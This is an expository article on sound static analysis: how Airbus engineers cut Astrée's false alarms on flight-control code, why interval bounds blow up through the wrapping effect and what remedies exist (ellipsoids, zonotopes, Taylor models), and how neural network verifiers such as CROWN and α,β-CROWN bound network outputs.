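Astrée's designers, Blanchet and colleagues, had tried to automate the cutting with a slicer, a tool that extracts all the code that can influence a chosen point. The extracts were too large to help. They noted that someone looking for the cause of an alarm can ignore any variable whose computed range is already reasonable, and they planned a slicer that would ignore those variables too.

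When a change works on the reduced example, the engineers put it into the full program and rerun the six-hour analysis. Souyris and Delmas advise starting with alarms in functions that the program uses in many places. The companion paper adds that it helps to start early in the data flow, because one loose range there can cause many alarms further on.

### From 467 alarms to 11

No directive could help with SYNC. Airbus sent the reduced example to Astrée's developers, who found that the analyser was widening too often. In SYNC the output depends on the stored gap and the next gap depends on the output, so frequent widening lets their bounds raise each other. The developers delivered a new version with an option to widen less often. Widening half as often removed every SYNC alarm, and 327 other alarms remained.

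Many of these pointed to a single function, G\_P, which looks up values in a table with two inputs and interpolates between them. Its last instruction computes

(Z₂ · (y − C[r]) + Z₁ · (C[g] − y)) / (C[g] − C[r]).

Here y is one of the inputs, C lists the points where the table has entries for that input, r is the index of the point just below y, and g is the index of the next point. Z₁ and Z₂ are the values already interpolated at those two points. Astrée reported that the divisor could be zero. The engineers read the code and saw that g always equals r + 1, and that neighbouring points in the table they examined are more than 1 apart. So the divisor is always greater than 1.

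A table with points at 0, 10, 25 and 45 shows how the analyser lost this fact. When the segment is unknown, interval analysis puts C[g] in [10, 45] and C[r] in [0, 25], so their difference lies in [-15, 45], which contains 0. If the analyser takes each segment separately, it finds divisors of 10, 15 and 20.

The engineers used trace partitioning to get this separate treatment. They inserted one directive after the last instruction that changes r, to make Astrée split the analysis by the value of r, and another after the last instruction that reads r, to merge the cases again. On the next full run, the number of alarms fell from 327 to 11.

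Two directives could remove 316 alarms because the alarms shared causes. Astrée lists an alarm separately for each chain of calls that leads to it, and many parts of the program call G\_P. The bad division also gave the function's result an enormous range, which set off further overflow alarms in harmless code that used it.

The directives did not weaken the proof. A request for partitioning only tells Astrée where to analyze the code in more detail, and the tool still has to establish that the divisor is never zero. But Astrée relies on a stated input range without checking it. *Astrée: Proving the Absence of Runtime Errors* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that copies the position of a hardware switch into a one-byte variable. Astrée has no information about the switch, so it warns that the value may not fit. The switch has eight positions, and the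 alarm disappears once the user states a range of 0 to 7. If someone later installs a different switch, the proof may no longer hold. Astrée lists all such assumptions in its report so that engineers can recheck them when the program or its environment changes.

### The alarms that were true

One of the last 11 alarms concerned this line:

```
MODULE_NUMBER = 0x80000000 + 0x38343031;
```

The numbers are in hexadecimal notation, and MODULE\_NUMBER is a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. The first constant is 2,147,483,648, one too large for that type, so under the C standard it becomes an unsigned integer. The sum, 3,090,427,953, is also unsigned. It is too large for MODULE\_NUMBER, and the standard leaves the stored value up to the compiler.

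Souyris and Delmas note that most compilers will handle this code without trouble. On an ordinary machine the stored value would be -1,204,539,343, the same as after their suggested correction, which replaces the first constant with (-2147483647-1). The program would thus probably have behaved as its author intended. The alarm was still true, because Astrée checks a program against the language standard, which does not guarantee that value.

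The companion paper describes a true alarm that looks more dangerous. The program divides 460,800 by the sum of two hardware registers. It tests that each register holds at least 25, then reads both again for the division. Hardware can change a register at any moment, so both could have dropped to zero since the test.

### What the result of zero covered

Souyris and Delmas conclude that a non-expert user from industry reduced false alarms to zero. The user had to supply only a few clues to help the analyser find the program's invariant, not the invariant itself. Souyris and Delmas credit a willingness to read code and some knowledge of how abstract interpretation works.

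"Non-expert" needs some qualification. The drop from 467 to 327 alarms depended on an option that the developers wrote after Airbus sent them the problem. Of the last 11 alarms, the two papers describe only the two true ones, so we can't tell from them how much work the other nine took.

A different program in the companion paper shows more clearly that users cannot remove every false alarm themselves. The program converts messages between formats and only just belongs to the family of programs Astrée was designed for. For each of 52 kinds of message, one table gives the position in a second table where reading starts and the number of entries to read. The starting positions go up to 1,117 and the numbers of entries up to 342. Interval analysis combined the two maxima, which produced an alarm that the program might read position 1,458. It never reads past position 1,118, where the meaningful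 data end. Partitioning by kind of message gave Astrée a nearly exact limit on the sum of the two numbers, but the alarm remained until the developers improved how the octagon and interval domains exchange information.

The companion paper concludes that customers of such a tool need to work closely with its supplier, since any change to a program can make the analysis too imprecise again. Kästner and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that sells Astrée, report that users rarely have to change the settings as their software evolves. Both can be true if program changes rarely make the analysis too imprecise, but users need the supplier's help when they do.

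Even a perfect result would have proved only that the program was free from run-time errors. Souyris and Delmas write that such a proof is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". Airbus was also working on separate analyses of running time, memory use and floating-point accuracy, and Souyris and Delmas describe all of these together as a first step. A program could pass them all and still move a control surface the wrong way.

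### The workload on later programs

Airbus has had much more trouble with concurrent programs. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) reports 1,095 alarms left on the first large program that AstréeA analysed, even with 2,302 directives in the code. An engineer then analysed a similar program for another aircraft, and a colleague who had never used AstréeA analysed a later version of it.

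Miné and Delmas consider one alarm per 500 hand-written lines and one per 10,000 generated lines acceptable for software of this kind, which is less critical than flight control. They also give the share of lines without alarms, from which one can work out how close each study came:

| Program | Total lines | Alarms | Hand-written lines per alarm | Generated lines per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
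| First program, analysed by researchers | 2.1 million | 1,095 | 125 | 5,000 |
| Second program, analysed by an engineer | 1.9 million | 8,573 | 32 | 480 |
| Later version, analysed by another engineer | 2.2 million | 10,735 | 25 | 480 |
| Target | | | 500 | 10,000 |

They describe the target as almost reached. That is generous even for the first program, and the engineers' results were 15 to 21 times worse than the target. For certification, somebody must show that each remaining alarm is false by more expensive means, such as code review. The only software Miné and Delmas could name for which Astrée had reached zero false alarms was synchronous fly-by-wire software, the family it was built for.

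Airbus has since reduced the work of setting up an analysis. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which engineers write their designs in formal languages, and a compiler generates the input ranges for Astrée and the output ranges that engineers expect. Code and design reviews then consist mostly of examining the tools' warnings.

Language models can now do part of the investigation, at least on other kinds of code. In the system presented in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model writes a small C program around each warning, much like a reduced example at Airbus, and a sound analyser checks whether the error is possible. On warnings about Android kernel drivers, the system removed 102 of 160 false alarms. An error ruled out in the small program is ruled out in the real code only if the small program allows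 every state that the real code can reach. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents that judge the alarms themselves can filter out most false ones but may also suppress real vulnerabilities, a risk that rules them out as part of a proof.

### What the method needs from the code

The backward search depends on the engineer understanding what the variables represent. The output of SYNC has a name, a place in a block diagram and a plausible size, so the engineer notices that a range of over a million is suspicious. Nobody has a comparable expectation for the value of a single neuron in a neural network.

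The search also works only if precision is lost at a specific point. Ranges in the Airbus program were reasonable up to SYNC or G\_P and absurd after it, and a change there fixed everything downstream. If every operation had loosened the bounds a little, tracing them backwards would not have led to a single cause.

Once the engineers had found the relevant code, they could work out why it was safe. The argument for G\_P uses two facts, that g equals r + 1 and that the points in the table are more than 1 apart. It was short and simple enough for a person to find and for Astrée to check after a hint. Such an argument existed because the programmers had designed the function to work that way.

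Finally, the engineers used the same definition of an error as the tool. The line with the two constants would probably have worked on any machine that Airbus used, and colleagues could have argued at length about whether it was an error, but the C standard settled the question. Astrée also checks for violations of programming guidelines and of conditions that users write into the code, and people set these too before the analysis starts.

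## Why do computed bounds grow when a calculation is repeated?

Some calculations loosen the bounds a little at every step, and a control loop can repeat such a step millions of times. The usual cause is the *wrapping effect*. After each step, the analyser encloses the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, and starts the next step from that shape. The true set rarely fills the box, so the corners contain states the system cannot reach. The next step carries these extra states along with the real ones, and the next box must enclose them all. The computed set can grow exponentially this way while the exact set stays small, as Revol (2022) explains in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*.

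*On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher, 2016) reports that Ramon Moore, a pioneer of interval arithmetic, first observed the effect in 1965. He was computing guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations, which describe how a physical system changes over time.

### A turning square

Moore's classic example is a system whose state moves in a circle. Suppose the state is a point (x, y), and each step turns it by 45 degrees around the origin:

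new x = (x + y) / √2, new y = (y − x) / √2.

The starting states fill a square 2 wide, with x and y both in [-1, 1]. After one 45-degree turn the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 2√2 wide. A second turn brings the real square upright again, still 2 wide, but the analyser turns the box instead, and the smallest upright box around that is 4 wide.

| Turns of 45 degrees | Width of the smallest box around the true square | Width of the computed box |
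|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 |

After eight turns, the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

Shorter steps can make this worse. A turn by an angle α of up to 90 degrees multiplies the width of the box by cos α + sin α, a factor that Neumaier (2002) derives in *Taylor forms*. If the square makes a full rotation in 360 turns of one degree, each turn widens the box by less than 2%, but the final box is about 480 times as wide as the square. Turns of 90 degrees cause no growth, because the turned square fills its box exactly.

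In the rotation, each formula contains x once and y once, so interval arithmetic finds the exact range of the new x and of the new y. Precision is lost when these ranges are combined into a box, which cannot record how the new x and y are related. In X − 0.2 \* X, by contrast, precision is lost within a single expression because X appears twice. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) treats these as two separate problems.

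Neumaier instead treats wrapping as a special case of the first problem. Substituting the formulas for all eight turns into each other gives expressions in which the original x and y appear many times, and these simplify to x and y. Simplifying would remove the wrapping in this example, but an endless loop has no final expression to simplify.

### The minus signs that widths ignore

Many repeated calculations have the form x := Ax, where x is a list of numbers describing the state and A is a fixed matrix. After n steps, the true set of states is Aⁿ applied to the starting set. But each step multiplies the list of interval widths by |A|, which is A with all its minus signs removed. This is because multiplying an interval by -0.9 changes its width by the same factor as multiplying it by 0.9, and the widths of two intervals add up whether one adds or subtracts the intervals.

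In the long run, the growth per step depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, repeated multiplication shrinks any vector towards zero. For the 45-degree turn, the spectral radius of A is 1 and that of |A| is √2.

Revol applies the rule to a digital filter:

x(n) = 1.8 x(n−1) − 0.9 x(n−2) + input.

The state consists of the last two outputs. The eigenvalues of A are the solutions of λ² − 1.8λ + 0.9 = 0, a pair of complex numbers with absolute value √0.9, or about 0.949, so the filter is stable and any disturbance dies away. The interval widths follow the same recurrence without the minus sign on 0.9 x(n−2). The equation then becomes λ² − 1.8λ − 0.9 = 0, and its larger solution is about 2.208, so the widths more than double at every step.

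The real filter is stable because successive outputs are usually close together, so −0.9 x(n−2) cancels about half of 1.8 x(n−1). A box allows the highest x(n−1) to occur with the lowest x(n−2), in which case the two terms don't cancel at all.

In Revol's experiment, the input term is 0.047 times the sum of three readings, each between 9.95 and 10.05. The first output is 0 and the second lies between 1 and 1.1.

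| Step | Output in one simulation | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 117 |
| 20 | 9.2 | about 320,000 |
| 100 | 14.1 | about 10³³ |
| 500 | 14.1 | about 4 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

With a clock tick of 10 milliseconds, the width would exceed the largest single-precision number in just over a second.

Widening with thresholds worked for X := 0.9 \* X + 0.2, but here every threshold the analyser tried would fail, because no finite interval holds from one step to the next. If the last two outputs lie anywhere in [-M, M], the next one can be as large as 2.7M, even without any input.

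### An ellipse that fits the filter

This is the kind of code for which Blanchet and colleagues wrote their domain based on ellipses. In their notation, one filter step is

```
X' := a*X - b*Y + t
Y  := X
X  := X'
```

where X is the latest output, Y the one before it and t the input. The invariant they found is quadratic. Suppose that t never exceeds tₘ in absolute value. Their Proposition 1 then reads:

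A filter step preserves the constraint X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k if 0 < b < 1, a² − 4b < 0 and k ≥ (tₘ / (1 − √b))².

The condition a² − 4b < 0 means that the constraint describes an ellipse. To see why the proposition holds, write Q(X, Y) for X² − aXY + bY² and leave out the input at first. A step replaces (X, Y) by (aX − bY, X). Substituting these values into Q and cancelling terms gives

Q(aX − bY, X) = b · Q(X, Y).

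So each step multiplies Q by exactly b, and √Q by √b. Because Q describes an ellipse, √Q behaves like a length, and adding the input to X can increase √Q by at most tₘ. A state with √Q ≤ √k therefore moves to one with √Q ≤ √b · √k + tₘ. This new bound is at most √k if √k ≥ tₘ / (1 − √b), which is the condition on k.

Revol's filter has a = 1.8 and b = 0.9. It meets the first two conditions, since b lies between 0 and 1 and 3.24 − 3.6 = −0.36. For inputs between -1 and 1, tₘ is 1, and the smallest permitted k is (1 / (1 − √0.9))², or about 379.7. The ellipse's furthest extent in the X direction then gives

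|X| ≤ 2 √(bk / (4b − a²)) = 2 √(0.9 × 379.7 / 0.36) ≈ 62.

This bound holds for any number of steps if the filter starts inside the ellipse. An input that switches between 1 and -1 at the worst moments can push the real output to about 40, so the bound is about one and a half times as large as necessary. For the inputs in Revol's experiment, tₘ is about 1.42 and the bound is 87. The simulated output never goes much above 22, so this bound is loose, but it easily rules out an overflow.

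The calculation so far assumes exact arithmetic. Blanchet and colleagues add a term for floating-point rounding, which changes the bound of 62 by only about 0.001 in single precision.

The *ellipsoid domain* stores a value of k for each relevant pair of variables. For each assignment of the right form, the analyser computes the new k from the old one, then uses the ellipse to tighten the variables' intervals. The domain must also handle resets, because the program sometimes restarts a filter by assigning new values to X and Y. If the analyser has established only that both lie in [-100, 100], it must start with k = 37,000. If it has also established that they are equal, Q simplifies to (1 − a + b)X², and k = 1,000 is enough.

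Jérôme Feret, a member of the team, later refined the method. The ellipse treats every input as if it pushed in the worst direction, whatever the filter has done before. As Feret explains in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, one can instead expand the formula over the most recent inputs, calculate exactly how much each contributes to the output, and use the ellipse only for the small remainder and the rounding errors. Feret (2005) reports the effect on three programs in *Numerical Abstract Domains for Digital Filters*:

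| Lines of C | False alarms without filter domains | With simplified filter domains | With expanded filter domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 574 | 3 | 0 |
| 216,000 | 207 | 0 | 0 |
| 379,000 | 790 | 0 | 0 |

On the longest program, the expanded version was also the fastest, because the analyser needed fewer passes to find stable bounds. It took about 10 hours, compared with 11.5 hours without filter domains and 30 hours with the simplified ones.

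### Turning the box with the system

The ellipsoid domain suits one kind of code, but mathematicians working on differential equations needed remedies that would work for equations they did not know in advance.

A simple remedy is to enclose the set less often. If A never changes, the analyser can calculate Aᵏ exactly and apply it as a single step, with k large enough that the spectral radius of |Aᵏ| is below 1. For Revol's filter, k = 10 is enough: the spectral radius is 2.208 for |A| and 0.78 for |A¹⁰|. In coordinates that make the ellipse a circle, each filter step turns the state by about 18 degrees, so ten steps make roughly half a turn and a box lands almost on top of itself. Revol found this method fast and accurate but calls it ad hoc, since it depends on applying the same matrix at every step.

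A more general idea is to let the box turn. The analyser stores the set as a centre plus B·r, where r is an ordinary box and the matrix B describes a set of tilted axes. Nedialkov and colleagues explain the main methods as different choices of B:

- Moore's original method keeps B fixed, so the box stays upright.
- The *parallelepiped method* multiplies B by A at every step, so the axes follow the motion exactly. This is perfect for the turning square. But if A stretches some directions more than others, the axes gradually line up with each other and the shape becomes a thin needle. Enclosing even a tiny rounding error in a needle-shaped set can then require a huge one. Neher and colleagues write that breakdown is the rule with this method.
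- Rudolf Lohner's method, from a thesis of 1988, also follows the motion but straightens the axes at every step so that they remain at right angles. It uses a standard procedure called QR factorisation. The new box is a little too large each time, but it never becomes a needle.

For a fixed matrix A with a full set of eigenvectors, a theoretical bound for Lohner's method depends on powers of the spectral radius of A instead of |A|. Nedialkov and colleagues call the method the most successful general scheme so far, though they cite an example by Wolfgang Kühn on which it fails badly.

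Lohner's method factorises a matrix at every step, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. The extra time was acceptable in Revol's tests. With 100 variables, the method took 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, while plain intervals took about 0.015. But on randomly generated stable matrices, the bounds from all the tilted-box methods eventually diverged, typically after 30 to 50 steps. Revol used a basic factorisation without the column sorting that Lohner recommends, so the tests may understate the method's accuracy.

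### Zonotopes and the cost of remembering

The analyser can record where each uncertainty came from instead of choosing better axes. *Affine arithmetic*, developed in the 1990s, represents every variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each standing for an unknown number between -1 and 1. Variables that depend on the same uncertainty share a symbol, so X − X gives exactly 0.

Several variables written in this way together describe a *zonotope*, a centrally symmetric shape with flat sides. Each noise symbol has a weight in every variable, and these weights form a vector called a generator. Applying a matrix A to a zonotope means multiplying its centre and every generator by A. The result is exact and needs no larger shape to enclose it, so after eight turns of 45 degrees the square is still its original size.

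Zonotopes also work well on Revol's filter. The starting uncertainty fades, and the uncertainty in the inputs leaves a final range of 14.1 ± 0.28. The ellipse gave only a limit of 87, because Proposition 1 uses the input's largest size and does not account for how little the input varies. In *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, Rump and Kashiwagi similarly found that over 100 steps of another common filter, interval widths grew exponentially while affine widths stayed level.

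Each step's input adds a new noise symbol, so a ten-hour run with 3.6 million clock ticks would produce 3.6 million generators for a filter with two state variables. Analysers therefore limit the *order* of a zonotope, which *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) defines as the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. When the order gets too high, they replace some generators with a smaller number that enclose them.

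The simplest replacement is a box, but *RAZeR* (2026) shows that repeatedly boxing the generators brings back the wrapping effect. It argues for measuring how much each merger widens the bounds, both immediately and over later steps. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) describes a program that monitors a running system and chooses among several ways of merging, taking into account how each would affect future mergers.

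Even tiny uncertainties can make bounds grow when a calculation is repeated. Rump and Kashiwagi tested the Hénon map, a simple nonlinear formula used to study chaos. Interval arithmetic gave infinite bounds after 46 steps. Affine arithmetic kept the bounds small only when each step's rounding errors had their own noise symbol. When the program combined these errors, the bounds became infinite after 74 steps.

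Affine arithmetic is also slow. In Revol's tests with ten variables, it took over 8 seconds, about 500 times as long as Lohner's method. With 100 variables, it took more than 70 seconds, and its bounds eventually diverged too. It can also be less precise than plain interval arithmetic on nonlinear operations. If X lies in [1, 3], the usual affine rule for multiplication puts X · X in [-1, 9], while interval arithmetic gives [1, 9]. Rump and Kashiwagi's program avoids this by keeping an interval alongside each affine form.

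### Taylor models for curved sets

A nonlinear system can bend a square into a crescent, and any box or zonotope around a crescent includes the hollow. *Taylor models* can follow the curve. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that covers the error. For example, Neher and colleagues show that for x between -0.69 and 0.69,

eˣ lies in 1 + x + x²/2 + [-0.112, 0.112].

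The analyser calculates with the polynomial symbolically, so it keeps the relations between variables, and uses interval arithmetic only for the remainder.

Moore combined Taylor expansions with error intervals in his 1962 thesis. Neumaier traces the modern form of this method to Oscar Lanford around 1980 and to a detailed account by Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Hans Koch and Peter Wittwer in 1984. Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and their colleagues popularized it from 1996.

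Neumaier rejects as unfounded Berz's claim that Taylor models practically eliminate the wrapping effect, because the remainder is still an interval and wraps like any other. In one of his examples, each step multiplies by a matrix A with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Real errors roughly double at each step, but the remainder interval grows about tenfold despite the polynomial, because the spectral radius of |A| is 10. Over ten steps, a real error grows by a factor of about a thousand and the remainder interval by about ten billion.

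Berz and Makino's answer was *shrink wrapping*, which enlarges the polynomial part slightly so that it absorbs the remainder. On linear systems this resembles the parallelepiped method and fails in the same cases. They later added *preconditioning*, which has the same stabilising effect as Lohner's right-angled axes.

Taylor models take a lot of computation because the number of terms rises steeply with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 10 in six variables can have 8,008 coefficients. The extra computation can be worthwhile, though. Neumaier reports a comparison with Lohner's program on the orbit of an asteroid, in which Makino tuned both programs. With Taylor models, the excess per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller, but the computation took about 60 times as long. Lohner's program completed only about three revolutions.

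### Where the right shape came from

In all these cases, the solution was to enclose the states in a shape that moves as the system moves. Lohner's method and zonotope methods compute this shape automatically from the equations as the calculation proceeds. By themselves, however, they give bounds only for a chosen number of steps. A program analyser must find one set that holds on every pass through an endless loop, and must also combine the results of different branches. The smallest convex set around two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so each combination has to use a larger zonotope, which adds more states that the program cannot reach.

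The ellipse solves both problems, but Feret writes that a person has to find the general form of the property before the domain can compute the numbers. This form was easier to find because it was already known in control theory. Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues, in *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, note that linear control systems admit quadratic invariants, and they build on Feret's work to cover more of these systems.

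The person also needs to know which system the code implements. Blanchet and colleagues could read the constants a and b, which set the ellipse's proportions, from the program.

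## How are the outputs of a neural network bounded?

Data pass through a feed-forward network once, layer by layer, so an analyser needs no widening and does not have to find a set that holds on every pass through a loop. The wrapping effect can still make its bounds useless within a few layers.

A simple network has only two kinds of operation, weighted sums and activation functions. The weighted sums map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope because they are linear. The activation functions are nonlinear, so each method needs a way to enclose the set of outputs they produce.

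### An absolute value made of two neurons

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, because one of the two terms is always 0. For x in [−1, 1], y lies in [0, 1]. Interval analysis bounds each term separately by [0, 1], so it bounds their sum by [0, 2], even though the sum could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1.

A better analysis encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose an earlier step has shown that a neuron's weighted sum z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, the output is always 0. In both cases the neuron is *stable* and the analyser loses nothing. If l is negative and u positive, the output y = ReLU(z) satisfies

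y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The first two inequalities follow from the definition of ReLU. The third bounds the output above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For z ≥ 0 the output is z, and the inequality z ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l) simplifies to z ≤ u. For z < 0 the output is 0, and the inequality simplifies to z ≥ l. Both hold because we assume l ≤ z ≤ u.

The three constraints form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so researchers call this the *triangle relaxation*. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

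In the example, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1) / 2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1) / 2.

When the analyser adds these lines, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. Both terms are at least 0, so the analyser obtains the exact range, [0, 1]. Each line is loose on its own, but it bounds its neuron in terms of x, so the analysis keeps track of the input the two neurons share.

### Intervals, zonotopes and lines

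Interval propagation requires the least computation of any method. To compute the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. It stores two numbers per neuron and takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is on the order of n²L multiplications for L layers of n neurons each.

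AI2, which a group at ETH Zurich presented in 2018, brought zonotopes to the problem. It treated a ReLU as an ordinary analyser treats an "if", by following the positive and the negative case separately and joining the results. Such a join loses precision. DeepZ, from the same group and the same year, avoids the join. It encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram with slope λ = u / (u − l):

y = λz − λl/2 − (λl/2) · η,

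where η is a new noise symbol. The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle, but it fits the zonotope format. In the example, the two neurons become x/2 + 1/4 + η₁/4 and −x/2 + 1/4 + η₂/4. Their sum is 1/2 + (η₁ + η₂)/4, which again gives exactly [0, 1].

Two further methods, CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019), bound each neuron with one upper line and one lower line. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ αz, which is sound for any α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. Because each neuron has one lower line rather than the triangle's two, the analyser can compute bounds by substitution instead of solving an optimisation problem.

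To find an upper bound on an output, the analyser writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its linear upper bound, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its linear lower bound. The result is an expression in the previous layer's values. The analyser repeats this step layer by layer until the expression contains only the network's inputs, and only then substitutes the input ranges. Astrée does something similar when it substitutes one assignment into a later one, but here the analyser makes a substitution for every neuron.

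The choice of α can matter a lot. A network with connections that skip a layer might compute x − ReLU(x). For x in [-1, 1], the true range is [-1, 0].

| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | x − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [-1, 0] |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [-2, 1] |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | [0, 1] | [-1, 0.5] |
| Lines with α = 0 | [0, 1] | [-1, 1] |
| Lines with α = 1 | [0, 1] | [-1, 0] |

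In the last column the two values of α leave equal areas, so the area rule gives no reason to prefer the better one.

Zonotopes and back-substituted lines take about the same amount of computation. A zonotope can gain one noise symbol for every unstable neuron, and every later layer has to process all of them. The analyser has to repeat back-substitution for each hidden neuron, because it needs l and u to draw that neuron's triangle. In the worst case, both methods need roughly n³L² multiplications for L layers of n neurons. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, intervals need about ten million multiplications and the other two methods need tens of billions. A modern graphics processor handles that easily, since nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication.

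### What current verifiers add

These methods are now building blocks. A line or a parallelogram cannot follow the bend in a ReLU, and sometimes the bend decides the matter. The maximum of two inputs is y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the upper line gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which can reach 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1. No choice of α helps, because the loss is in the upper line.

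Splitting the neuron into its two cases does help. If x ≥ y, the output is x, and otherwise it is y, so it is at most 1 in both cases. In *branch and bound*, the verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits one neuron and bounds each case separately, continuing until it has proved every case or found a violation. In the worst case it still has to check every combination, about 10⁹⁰ of them for 300 ReLUs, so the method depends on bounds tight enough to settle most branches early.

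The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named for two refinements. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, a relative of the procedure that trains networks. It adjusts the slopes α in this way, so in the second example above α could move from 0 to 1 and give the exact answer. The β refinement uses the condition that defines a case. If that condition is g ≥ 0, then f ≤ f + βg throughout the case for any β ≥ 0, and the verifier can search for the β that gives the lowest upper bound.

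α,β-CROWN also adds constraints called cutting planes and passes some smaller networks to a general optimisation program. Other tools combine splitting with the older domains. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes itself as an abstract interpreter and works with several kinds of zonotope.

One can also bound several neurons jointly, which gives tighter bounds but is slow. As a compromise, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint bounds only for a small set of neurons chosen by a heuristic. This resembles Astrée's use of packs, except that the choice of neurons is a guess, whereas Astrée could determine its packs from the source code.

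The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much the additions matter, because one entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately left most of them out. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if neither proves the property. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs for α,β-CROWN. Simple methods were therefore enough to find most of the violations that any entrant found, but nearly three quarters of the proofs required additional methods. The simple methods would do better on an unselected set, because the proposers of some benchmarks had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove.

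### What the tools can solve

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or give an input that violates it. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. All tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits within one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours.

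*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points and solved 2,575 instances. NeuralSAT came second and solved 2,437 instances.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of them (94%). Vibecheck, a newcomer, solved 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances in a second track of less popular benchmarks.

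The figure of 94% needs some care. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, in which networks of about 4,000 parameters classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those. On the rest it solved 91%. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 | 100% | 2 |
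| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% | 3 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 3 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 1 |
| Aircraft taxiing from camera images | 203,000 | 60 | 100% | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 1 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The first attempts to check its ten properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have now solved every instance within the current limit of 116 seconds each.

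The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The quadrotor benchmark has the smallest network in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about it. The properties of the largest network, VGG-16, start from changes to a single pixel of an image, so a proof of one covers a very small part of the network's possible inputs.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The organisers penalise a claimed proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had already removed instances for which an attack found one. The scores alone therefore don't show whether ACT's method is much better or the tool has a bug.

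A learned policy for a walking robot often has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, or roughly 200,000 to 300,000 parameters. That is about the size of the taxiing network, so size alone would not make its outputs impossible to bound. Policies that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions are far larger. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16.

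The taxiing benchmark puts an image generator in front of the controller because a camera image has thousands of pixels, and the set of all realistic taxiway images is hard to describe. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may deliver others.

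### Easy networks and hard networks

Interval analysis failed on |x| because of the way the network computes it. Another network computes the same function on [-1, 1]:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

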